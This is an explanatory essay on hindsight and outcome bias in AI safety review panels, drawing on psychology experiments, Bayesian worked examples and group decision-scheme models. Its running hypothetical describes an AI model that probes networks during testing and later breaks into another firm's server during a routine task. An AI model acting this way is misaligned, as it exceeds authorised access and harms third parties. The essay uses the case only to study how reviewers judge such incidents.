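# Do review panels amplify or dampen hindsight and outcome bias in AI safety review?

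## Judging AI risk after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to judge it to have been more likely, inevitable or foreseeable than one would have judged it before. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the decider had the same information either way. Both occur wherever people review a choice after learning its consequences, and many reviews of artificial intelligence (AI) systems happen at that point. Suppose a company released an AI model in March, and in June the model broke into another firm's server while working on a routine task. In July the company asks five people, all of whom have read about the break-in, whether the model was safe to release.

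The five might sit on a safety review board, a committee that reads test results and decides, or advises, whether a developer should release a model or widen its access to other systems. Or they might be a red-team panel, whose members attack a model on purpose, for instance by trying to talk it into helping with a crime, and then have to agree on how serious its weaknesses are. Members of both bodies have to judge how dangerous a model is now, whether an earlier decision about it was sound, and whether an earlier test was good enough, and a meeting can shift from one question to another without anyone noticing. The break-in is evidence of the present danger, so the five should consider it when judging that danger. But a fair verdict on the March decision or the testers' work needs an ex ante judgment, one that rests only on what people knew before the outcome.

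A panel combines its members' views into one finding by discussion, vote or averaging. Whether this makes hindsight and outcome bias larger or smaller depends first on how those biases affect individual members.

### How the two biases differ

Say one member would have put the chance of a break-in at 10% in March, but now feels sure it had looked more like 40%. This is hindsight bias, and it makes the approval look worse because the member now remembers a higher risk. A second member accepts that the risk had looked like 10% but marks the approval down anyway because the break-in happened, which is outcome bias on its own. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes the two biases in this way, and notes that in real life they can combine to distort a judgment more than either would alone.

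Here, "outcome-driven distortion" means hindsight bias and outcome bias together. It excludes what people rightly learn from an outcome. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish the two by timing: hindsight is useful for current actions and future plans, but goes wrong when used to judge people who had to decide without it.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's short introduction, *Hindsight bias*, traces the experimental work on the bias partly to Paul Meehl's 1973 essay "Why I do not attend case conferences," a complaint about meetings where clinicians discuss a patient together, and partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the warnings before Pearl Harbor. The experiments tested people one at a time.

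In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage left out the result. Twenty students read only the passage (the foresight condition). The other eighty, in four groups, also read a sentence that gave one of four possible results as the true one (the hindsight condition). All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four results, with the estimates totaling 100%.

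| Result | Average probability from students who read no result | Average probability from students who read that this result occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, so three of the four hindsight groups had read a false outcome, but their estimates still rose. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events (the others were a near-riot in Atlanta and two therapy cases). Hindsight groups gave the reported result a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Unlikely results gained more than likely ones relative to their starting probability. This matters for AI incidents (events in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits) because reviewers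 will often have thought them improbable.

This first experiment does not quite prove an error, because a student who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have had they not known the result. The shift fell only slightly, to 9.2 points. The Gurkha story, which later writers like to retell, had an average shift of only about one point in this version, and Fischhoff saw no explanation beyond sampling error. A third experiment is the closest to the July panel's job. It asked 94 students to guess what other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Guessers who knew the result gave it 8.7 points more than guessers who did not, so they credited the other students with some of their own knowledge.

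### Searching for causes that fit

Fischhoff's students also rated the relevance of each piece of the passage on a seven-point scale, and these ratings varied with the result they were given too. One sentence described the British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those given no result. The first group had apparently come to see the sentence as a reason why Britain won.

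*I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) summarises causal model theory, Nestler, Blank and von Collani's explanation of hindsight bias. When people learn that something happened, they look for earlier facts that might have caused it. They favour facts that fit the result and give them more weight than facts that point elsewhere. The story they build leads to the known ending because they chose its parts with that ending in mind, so the event seems to have been likely all along. If they find no sufficient cause, the bias does not appear. A break-in with a neat explanation should therefore distort a review more than one that baffles the reviewers.

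Imagine that the March test log recorded forty odd behaviours, and that one of them was the model probing a network it had no reason to touch. After June that line looks like the warning. Yudkowsky made the general point about the Challenger space shuttle in a 2007 post, *Hindsight bias*: to prevent the disaster, engineers would have had to act on every warning sign that seemed as severe as the faulty O-rings, and hindsight hides the cost of such a policy. The fair question for the July panel is whether the March team should have held the release for any of the forty. (It may well be yes. A log with forty oddities in it is perhaps a reason to wait.)

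Von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge did. Von der Beck also found that people with more bias wrote more distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account could increase the reader's own bias. Both findings bear on review panels, which usually work from an incident report written after the event.

### Three components and two experimental designs

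Hindsight bias has three components, which don't always occur together. The first is memory distortion, in which people recall their earlier estimate as closer to the truth than it was. For example, a board member who voted for release may sincerely remember having had doubts. The second is inevitability, the belief that the event had to happen given the circumstances. The third is foreseeability, the belief that one knew, or could have known, that it was coming. Roese and Vohs arrange the three as levels, with foreseeability at the top, and von der Beck notes that somebody can remember a prediction perfectly and still think the result was bound to happen. A panel has little reason to blame the March team if it thinks the break-in was inevitable but that nobody could have seen it coming, whereas finding that it was foreseeable comes close to accusing them.

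Researchers measure the bias in two main ways. In the *memory design*, the same people give an estimate before the event and try to recall it afterwards, and the bias is the gap between the two numbers. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, the students tried to remember their estimates. In the *hypothetical design*, researchers compare separate groups. One group knows the result and answers as if it did not, and the other does not know the result. Fischhoff's second and third experiments used this design.

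Results from the memory design may not hold in the hypothetical design, or the reverse. A board member who wrote down an estimate in March is like a participant in a memory experiment, but can look the estimate up. An outside reviewer who arrives in July has no earlier estimate and has to imagine not knowing the outcome, as in the hypothetical design. Some of the distortion found with the memory design may also be a side effect of learning rather than a fault. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, reports that they found in 2023 that people's recollections shifted even when they had learned only the true values of *other* objects in the same domain, and that this shift was associated with better estimates for new objects.

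### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey had to hold the probabilities fixed to isolate outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions with all the relevant odds stated. In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart pain that has stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The gap averaged 0.70 over seven such pairs. Each student saw both versions of a case, spaced apart. Students gave both versions the same rating in nearly half of the pairs, often because they remembered their first answer.

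Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, as did the four who believed they had kept the outcome out of their ratings.

The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel to address the possible objection that, in a medical case, a death could hint at something the physician overlooked. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The fourth experiment returned to medicine and made clear that someone other than the deciding physician performed the operation. The bias persisted, and it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

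Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, as a real reviewer would. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations (*d*) when the physician made the choice and 0.77 when the patient did. These are large effects, though they come from a single scenario. The online sample also differed from the students in its views on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 people said they should not, and even they rated the successful decision 0.75 points higher. Some members of a review panel may therefore not accept the ex ante standard, even if the chair assumes they all do.

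### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is smaller on average than these outcome-bias figures. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, or a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a *d* of 0.39 from 95 studies. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. Almanac questions (such as the height of a mountain) produced larger effects than real events and case histories, and neutral outcomes produced larger effects than good or bad ones. An AI incident is a real event with a bad outcome, so hindsight bias in judging one may be a little smaller than average.

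Even a small effect can change a panel's verdict, because one changed vote can reverse a three-to-two split. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the share of people who would decide differently because of hindsight bias ranges from zero to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and on what people learn about the outcome.

Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60, but the two later attempts failed. One of these, reported by Seda and colleagues (2025) in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no difference between the groups, and a *d* of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. Because both studies copied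 the same experiment, the choice of design cannot explain their different results, and nobody seems to have a good explanation yet. The wider record still favours a real effect, though it is much harder to say how strong it will be in any one case. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, describes the bias as present in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings.

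### A clean record distorts too

If nothing had happened in June, the same bias would push the July panel's estimate of the risk down instead of up. Fischhoff's students who read of a British victory put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 14.3%, compared with 21.3% without that information. In the Nixon study, when people believed an event had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they actually had. Reviewers of an uneventful release can be expected to remember less worry than they felt and to judge the risk to have been smaller than it looked at the time.

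Luck affects credit for decisions in the same way. In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, students said how willing they were to let a classmate gamble on their behalf, before and after learning how the classmate's first two choices had gone. In one version, the classmate chose first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the classmate who lost had reasoned better, because a loss on the first card is a reason to switch from the unknown deck, while a win is a reason to stay with it. This is about the best evidence that good outcomes raise people's opinion of a decision maker as well as bad outcomes lowering it, but it is imperfect because the students learned the choices and the results together. The original heart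 experiment and its replication can't settle the point because, as Aiyer and colleagues note, neither had a group that rated the decision without being told an outcome.

Outcome bias can also distort how people judge decisions about testing. Baron and Hershey described a physician who skipped a cancer test that could not have changed the treatment, so skipping it was correct. Students rated the choice −9.3 when the patient turned out to have cancer and −1.0 when she did not, although in a later run the gap nearly vanished (−11.0 against −10.5). An AI developer could be blamed in the same way for skipping an uninformative test. Undeserved credit for good outcomes probably gets less attention because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

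### What "amplify" and "dampen" mean

To find out whether panels amplify or dampen these biases, a researcher needs judgments of the same case from four groups: lone reviewers who know the outcome, lone reviewers who do not, panels that know it, and panels that do not. The individual shift is the average judgment of the informed lone reviewers minus that of the uninformed ones. The panel shift is the same difference for panels. A panel *amplifies* the bias when its shift is larger than the individual shift and *dampens* it when its shift is smaller. If learning of the break-in moves lone reviewers from 10% to 25%, panels that move from 10% to 32% amplify the bias, and panels that move from 10% to only 17% dampen it. For outcome bias, the researcher can compare judgments made after a good outcome with those made after a bad one, as in the heart case.

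A panel that is harsher than its members by the same amount with and without the outcome neither amplifies nor dampens the bias. Whether a panel appears to amplify bias also depends on the unit of measurement. If knowing the outcome shifts individual reviewers' scores by an average of 10 points, and those scores have a standard deviation of 25, then *d* is 0.4. Panels that average the scores of four independent members will also shift by 10 points, but the standard deviation of their scores is halved, so *d* doubles to 0.8. Anyone comparing groups with individuals should therefore check the shift in raw points before treating a larger *d* as evidence of amplification.

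## When an incident should change a risk estimate

After the June break-in, the five reviewers may have to judge how risky the model is now, how risky it should have looked in March, and whether it was reasonable to release it then. The first is an ex post judgment, which uses everything known by July, including the break-in. For the other two, the break-in counts only as far as it reveals something the March team knew or could have found out.

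It is hard to separate how dangerous a model was from how dangerous it should have looked, because the model that broke into the server in June is the one the company released in March. The break-in is therefore also evidence of how dangerous the model was in March. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), a study of how courts use outcomes, gives the example of an exploding toaster. Dangerous toasters explode more often than safe ones, so an explosion is a reason to think that the toaster was dangerous when the shop sold it. But a model can be much more or less dangerous than the test results available at its release gave reason to think.

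### One failure in a hundred runs

Suppose a model is either low-risk, with one serious failure per 1,000 runs, or high-risk, with one per 50. The March tests leave a 10% chance that it is high-risk. The company releases the model, and after 100 runs the panel learns whether any ended in a serious failure.

A high-risk model has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of getting through 100 runs without a failure, so it has an 87% chance of failing at least once. For a low-risk model the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives:

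P(high-risk, given at least one failure) = (0.10 × 0.867) / (0.10 × 0.867 + 0.90 × 0.095) ≈ 50%

P(high-risk, given no failure) = (0.10 × 0.133) / (0.10 × 0.133 + 0.90 × 0.905) ≈ 1.6%

It may be easier to see with counts. Imagine 1,000 releases, all with the same March evidence:

| Type of model | At least one failure in 100 runs | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 87 | 13 | 100 |
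| Low-risk | 86 | 814 | 900 |
| Both | 173 | 827 | 1,000 |

Half of the 173 models that failed are high-risk, compared with 13 of the 827 that did not (1.6%). The panel should use these figures to update its estimate of a model's present risk, but it would be wrong to say that the March team "should have said 50%". In March nobody could tell which models would fail, and a team that said 50% about all of them would have overstated the share of high-risk models by a factor of five. It would also be wrong to say, after a clean record, that the risk was only ever 1.6%.

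The 50% also doesn't show whether the release was reasonable. On the March evidence, the chance of at least one serious failure in the first 100 runs was about 17%. Whether that was acceptable depends on how bad a failure would be, what the release was worth, and whether another week of testing would have helped. Wittlin gives the example of a father who bets half of his children's money on black at a casino, with a 52.6% chance of losing it. The result of the bet has no bearing on whether he was prudent, because everyone already knows the odds.

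Real panels don't start with two clearly defined types of model and a known prior of 10%. Most of the argument about hindsight is about what reviewers may infer when the earlier probability is itself uncertain.

### Why later estimates are often better

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that a risk estimate made after an accident is usually more accurate than one made before. People probably understood the danger of launching the Challenger space shuttle in cold weather far better after it exploded. The Exxon Valdez oil spill gave people information about how large companies choose their staff, because before the spill it might have seemed absurd that a major company would let a captain with a possible drinking problem take a supertanker through dangerous waters. Lempert was answering Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi, who had argued that hindsight bias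 makes juries bad at managing risk through punitive damages (payments meant to punish a wrongdoer). Lempert thought they had the main point backwards, since someone who manages risk wants the most accurate estimate for the future. Lempert also objected that their mock jurors never deliberated.

How far an incident should move a risk estimate depends on how much people already knew about the risk. In Lempert's contrasting case, doctors have given a vaccine 20 million times, with one serious reaction per 50,000 doses. That is about 400 reactions, so one more barely changes the rate, and a jury would be wrong to raise its estimate of the risk because of it. A newly released AI model is usually more like the shuttle, since it has a short record and no settled failure rate, so a first serious incident should often change its risk estimate a lot. A model with millions of logged runs on the same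 task is closer to the vaccine.

Lempert did not extend this argument to blame. Punishment for recklessness depends on how the act looked beforehand, and he accepted that hindsight bias can make reasonable conduct look reckless. So his argument would support the July panel in putting tighter limits on the model, but not in reprimanding the March testers.

### Judging what other people knew

The outcome is sometimes relevant even to blame. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, separates judgments about one's own earlier estimate from judgments about someone else's. He grants that it is irrational to use the outcome when asked what you yourself would have thought without it, but says hindsight bias about other people has what he calls a "rational twin". If the makers of a product were in a position to know how dangerous it was, and cannot or will not now disclose everything they knew, an accident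 is evidence about their state of mind. This is because the accident raises the estimate of how dangerous the product was, and such makers are more likely to have been worried about a dangerous product than a safe one.

Sanchirico uses two urns of 100 balls to show how large the justified shift is. One urn holds 75 red and 25 black balls, the other holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which one is used. Group 1 privately sees one ball, which the experimenter puts back. Then everyone sees a second ball, which is red. Group 2 must now estimate what Group 1 believed, after its private draw, about which urn was in use.

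Before the second ball, Group 2 should think it equally likely that Group 1 saw red or black. The red ball raises the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 75%, so the chance that Group 1 had also seen red becomes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. Members of Group 1 would have put the mostly red urn at 75% if they saw red and at 25% if they saw black. Group 2's best guess at Group 1's earlier estimate should therefore rise from 50% to about 56%, a shift of about 6 points, while its own estimate of the urn rises by 25. Anyone who concludes that Group 1 must have thought 75% has shifted their guess much too far. If Group 1 wrote down the color of its ball and Group 2 can see that record, the second ball should not change Group 2's guess at all.

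The full March logs, test reports and messages show a panel almost directly what people saw at the time, so the break-in adds little evidence about that. If the panel has only a two-page summary from a team that fears for its jobs, it may fairly treat the break-in as weak evidence that somebody saw a warning sign.

An American appeal court split over this kind of inference in 1988, in *Sherrod v. Berry*, which Wittlin discusses. A police officer had shot a driver who, he said, reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver had no weapon. The majority ruled that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. I think the dissenters were right, but their reasoning applies to review panels either way. If a tester recalls the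 model's network probing in March as brief and harmless, and the June break-in began with a long and aggressive version of the same probing, the panel has a reason to check the log.

The kind of harm matters, sometimes more than its severity. Wittlin notes that a sponge left inside a patient can be stronger evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack after surgery, because careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind, while heart attacks follow good and bad surgery at more similar rates. By the same reasoning, a break-in through a weakness on every standard test list reflects worse on the March testers than a more damaging break-in by a route nobody had imagined.

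### Hedden's defence of hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, defends more of what psychologists call hindsight bias. On his definition, people show hindsight bias when learning that a claim is true makes them think somebody's earlier evidence supported it more strongly than they had thought. If *H* is the claim and *S* is the degree to which the earlier evidence supported it, their expected value of *S* is higher after learning *H* than before. Hedden argues that a rational person should often respond this way, for two reasons.

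One reason to change a risk estimate after an incident is that reviewers may be missing evidence, much as in Sanchirico's argument. A long-serving railway worker, for example, has noticed things about a stretch of track that no briefing can convey to a jury. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if a train derails there, the evidence the jury hasn't seen probably pointed towards a derailment.

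Hedden's other reason applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. For example, an analyst might have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but only half remember the formula needed to interpret them. One version of the formula puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 99.9%, the other puts it at 0.1%, and the analyst considers them equally likely to be right. If an exposed person then turns out to have the cancer, the analyst's confidence in the first version should rise from 50% to 99.9%, by Bayes' rule. The analyst now has a better idea of what the same data supported all along.

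This is a good argument about evidence, but it applies less to blame. The March log may have supported a high risk estimate, in that a perfect reasoner would have inferred one from it. Competent testers may still have been unable to do so with the methods they had in March.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post that generalises Hedden's argument, gives an exact condition for when learning an outcome should change your guess about what you earlier believed. Let *p* be your earlier estimate of an event's probability, which you may not know precisely. Learning that the event happened should raise your best guess at *p* exactly when you expect *p* to have a positive covariance with the event, meaning that *p* tended to be higher when the event was going to happen. The shift is therefore rational for people who are unsure what they thought and trust their own judgment, but not for people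 who know exactly what they thought, for instance because the odds were clear. A reader of the post objected that an answer about an earlier estimate should never draw on later information. This dispute does not affect a board member with a written estimate from March, who can consult it directly.

Hedden calls his defence partial because people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or shift to protect their self-esteem. Sanchirico likewise allows that people may make an irrational shift in addition to the rational one. Sanchirico adds that if people otherwise learn too little from outcomes about what others knew, hindsight bias may compensate for this, and removing it would do harm. None of these arguments establishes how much of the shift people make is justified, and experiments are needed to find out.

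### Experiments with uninformative outcomes

Psychologists had seen the problem long before 2019. Baron and Hershey distinguished information that only the decision maker had from information that the judge shared, and accepted that outcomes are fair evidence about the unshared part. This is why they stated all the odds in their medical cases. Sanchirico replies that readers could still imagine the physician knowing something more about the particular patient. Hershey and Baron later criticised other research on judging by outcomes for failing to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that researchers can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias. A review panel, unlike a researcher, has to settle that question.

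Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment partly answers Hedden. Each of its four hindsight groups was told a different result, and the probabilities they gave to those results add up to about 171%, so they cannot all have been right about what the passage supported. Missing evidence also cannot explain the later experiment in which students guessed the answers of others who had read exactly the same material. But Hedden can reply that the students did not know three of the four results were false, so each may have reasoned well from the result they were given. Ruling out this reply would require an experiment in which the people judging know that the outcome was luck.

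*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports an experiment with 266 students at two American universities. One player, the agent, could spend money to improve another player's chance of winning a prize. A random draw then decided whether that second player, the principal, won. Principals saw exactly how much the agent had spent, so they could learn nothing more about effort from the draw. They could then pay to punish the agent. They punished bad luck as heavily as they would have punished a fall in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When principals had to decide before seeing the draw, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort, so knowing the outcome had apparently led them to give less weight to the information that mattered.

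Disappointment at losing the prize cannot be the whole explanation, because Brownback and Kuhn found the same 1.4 figure among outsiders who had no stake in the prize and paid for punishments out of their own money. Other outsiders saw one round and estimated the agent's average effort across all rounds. Bad luck lowered their estimates as much as a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in the effort they saw. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports a similar effect when agents chose between a lottery and a safe asset on a principal's behalf. Principals blamed agents for the lottery's result whichever option they had chosen.

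Baron and Hershey (1988) suggested a likely explanation, which is that people overextend a useful rule. In ordinary life, the person who made a decision usually knows more than the person judging it, and bad results are a fair clue to bad decisions. People then keep using the clue where it no longer applies. If so, the habit has the reasonable origin that defenders of hindsight claim, but it still leads to the errors that experimenters report. The cleanest of these experiments concern outcome bias, however. For hindsight bias, it remains unclear how much of the usual shift in judgment is error. Legal scholars are still divided too. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes one camp that thinks outcomes distort findings of fault and another that thinks people update on them properly.

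### The cases nobody reviews

Now suppose the company convenes a panel after every serious failure and at no other time. Its panels will examine 173 of the 1,000 releases in the table. They notice that 138 of those 173 models, about 80%, had probed a network during testing, and they recommend that the company hold back any model that does so.

The recommendation could be excellent or worthless, and the panels can't tell which from the cases they have seen. It depends on the other 827:

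| How common probing is among models that never failed | Probing models that failed | Probing models that did not fail | Share of probing models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 83 | 62% |
| 80% | 138 | 662 | 17% |

Probing is a strong warning if it is rare among the models that never failed. If it is as common among them as among the failures, a model that probes is no more likely to fail than any other, and the March team was right to give it little attention. Reviewers can't settle this by reasoning better about the 173 cases, or even by eliminating hindsight bias, because they need the rate of probing among the models that never failed, and nobody has opened those files. Lempert found a similar mistake in Hastie and Viscusi's work, which concentrated on cases in which juries awarded punitive damages and ignored those in which a wrongdoer deserved to pay and did not.

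Selection can also lead a panel to count an incident twice. Wittlin points out that every negligence case involves an injury, so jurors cannot use the injury to distinguish one case in court from another. The injury is still evidence of carelessness, because careless drivers make up a larger share of those who hit someone while changing lanes than of all those who change lanes. A juror should therefore start from the rate of carelessness among all drivers and adjust for the collision. Likewise, an AI panel should start from the 10% of all releases that are high-risk and raise its estimate to 50% because of the failure. But experienced reviewers may remember that about half of the models they have examined were high-risk, and start from there. That 50% already includes the effect of a failure, so adjusting for the failure again raises their estimate to 90%.

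When developers choose what a panel sees, the selection can instead favor good outcomes. In another version of Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, agents could decide whether the principal saw the draw before setting the punishment. They were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal good luck. A panel that relies on voluntary reports may hear about too many releases without incidents and too few failures.

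### Telling learning from distortion in a panel's report

If the panel writes that the March testers should have taken the probing seriously, it should be able to point to something from before the release, such as a log entry, a published case of the same behaviour, or a standard test that the team skipped. The June break-in may have led the panel to this evidence, but the break-in cannot substitute for it.

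The panel should next ask whether it would have written the same sentence about the same log if nothing had happened in June. If not, it should be able to name the fact about March that the break-in revealed. Sometimes the panel will answer, as Hedden would, that the break-in exposed a mistake in how everyone read the evidence. This answer is legitimate if the panel can describe the mistake, explain how a competent tester could have avoided it in March, and apply the corrected reading to models that have caused no trouble.

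If the report gives numerical estimates, arithmetic can also be used to check them. In the worked example, at least one failure in 100 runs multiplies the odds that a model is high-risk by about nine, which raises a 10% chance to 50%. A panel that puts the chance at 10% for March and 50% for July has learned from the failure. If it instead puts the chance at 50% for both dates, it has made a mistake, because if 50% was right for March, the July figure should be 90%. The panel has either left the failure out of its July estimate or counted it in its March estimate, before it happened.

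## A model of how members' bias becomes a panel's bias

Suppose that before the July meeting each of the five reviewers privately judges whether the model was safe or unsafe to release, based on the March evidence alone. Knowing about the break-in makes each of them more likely to answer "unsafe". How much it raises the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from the panel depends on how the panel turns five answers into one verdict. The effect on the panel can be several times larger or smaller than the effect on a single member.

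In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found no consistent pattern in earlier studies of groups and individuals, then worked out when groups amplify their members' bias and when they dampen it. They used the social decision scheme model, which J. H. Davis published in 1973. A decision scheme is the rule, formal or informal, that turns members' first opinions into the panel's finding.

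### When using the outcome is a "sin of commission"

Kerr and colleagues call it a "sin of commission" when people use information they ought to ignore, as when a defendant's good looks sway a juror. They list hindsight bias as another example.

Knowledge of the outcome belongs in this category only when the question is ex ante and the break-in reveals nothing about what the March team could have known. When the panel judges the present danger, ignoring the break-in would be a "sin of omission". The model's arithmetic is the same in every case, because it describes how strongly information affects groups and individuals, whether or not they should use it. So a panel that is swayed more by the break-in than its individual members are when judging the March team may also learn more from it than they would when judging the present danger.

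### From five opinions to one verdict

Let *p* be the chance that a member starts out favoring "unsafe". If the members form their first opinions independently, the chance that exactly *k* of the five do so is

π(*k*) = [5! / (*k*! (5 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*)

The list π contains these chances, one for each possible split. The decision scheme is a matrix, *D*, with a row for each split and a column for each verdict. Each entry is the chance that a panel starting from that split ends with that verdict. Multiplying π by *D* gives *P* = π*D*, the list of chances that the panel reaches each verdict.

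Suppose the break-in raises *p* from 0.40 to 0.60. The table shows the chance of each split and, for four schemes, the "unsafe" column of *D*.

| Members starting at "unsafe" | Chance if *p* = 0.40 | Chance if *p* = 0.60 | Majority | Proportional | Equiprobability | Any one member can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
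| 2 | 0.346 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.346 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.259 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under majority rule, the panel's chance of finding the release unsafe is the sum of the last three rows, which is 0.32 without the break-in and 0.68 with it.

The individual shift, *b*, is here 0.20, and the panel shift, *B*, is about 0.37. Relative bias, *RB* = *B* − *b*, is positive when a panel amplifies the bias and negative when it dampens it. Here it is about 0.17. (Kerr and colleagues measure both shifts as distances between whole sets of verdict probabilities. With two verdicts this only multiplies every figure by the square root of two.)

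The four schemes describe different ways for a panel to behave:

- In a *majority* scheme, the larger side wins. This type has the widest experimental support, especially for tasks without a clear standard of correctness, such as jury verdicts and matters of attitude.
- In a *proportional* scheme, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the members. Kerr and colleagues knew of no task on which groups behave exactly like this, but it is a useful baseline because it always gives an *RB* of zero.
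- In an *equiprobability* scheme, every opinion with at least one supporter has the same chance. Groups may come close to this when members care little about the issue or a lot about harmony.
- In a *truth-wins* scheme, one member with the right answer is enough to convince the rest. If "unsafe" is the right answer, the arithmetic is the same as for a rule that lets any one member block a release, although there the lone member wins by veto and not by persuasion.

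### The same bias, amplified or dampened

Now suppose the case for the March release was strong, so that the break-in moves each member only from 0.05 to 0.15.

| Scheme | Panel's chance of "unsafe" when members move from 0.40 to 0.60 | Panel's chance of "unsafe" when members move from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.40 to 0.60 (unchanged) | 0.05 to 0.15 (unchanged) |
| Majority | 0.32 to 0.68 (amplified) | 0.001 to 0.027 (dampened) |
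| Equiprobability | 0.47 to 0.53 (dampened) | 0.11 to 0.28 (amplified) |
| Any one member can block | 0.92 to 0.99 (dampened) | 0.23 to 0.56 (amplified) |

Majority rule makes the more popular verdict more common among panels than among individual members. Similarly, in the American presidential election of 1992, a lead of about 6 points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college, because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. If the outcome moves the share of members voting "unsafe" from one side of 50% to the other, majority rule widens the gap between the two sets of panels. If the share stays close to 0% or close to 100% in both sets, majority rule pushes both further towards that end and the gap narrows. For example, a five-member panel votes "unsafe" only if at least three members do, which rarely happens when each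 has a 15% chance of doing so.

The size of the individual bias therefore doesn't determine whether a panel amplifies or dampens it. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a 10-point bias among jurors. Majority rule would enlarge the bias if it moved jurors' conviction rate from 45% to 55%, and shrink it if it moved the rate from 5% to 15%. Kerr and two colleagues tested this prediction with mock juries in 1999. In a five-member panel, majority rule amplifies a small shift when *p* is between about 0.24 and 0.76, and a blocking rule does so when *p* is below about 0.33.

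Letting any reviewer block a release may well be the cautious choice before the release. But if any one member can also put an adverse finding into a report on an earlier decision, the outcome affects the panel most when nearly every member thinks the decision was sound. A good outcome can sway the panel as easily as a bad one. If three months without an incident lower each member's chance of objecting from 0.15 to 0.05, the chance that anyone objects falls from 0.56 to 0.23.

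Adding members to a panel generally changes the size of the distortion but not its direction. If bias raises each member's probability of voting a given way from 0.40 to 0.60, and members vote independently, the probability that a majority votes that way rises from 0.35 to 0.65 on a panel of three and from 0.25 to 0.75 on a panel of eleven.

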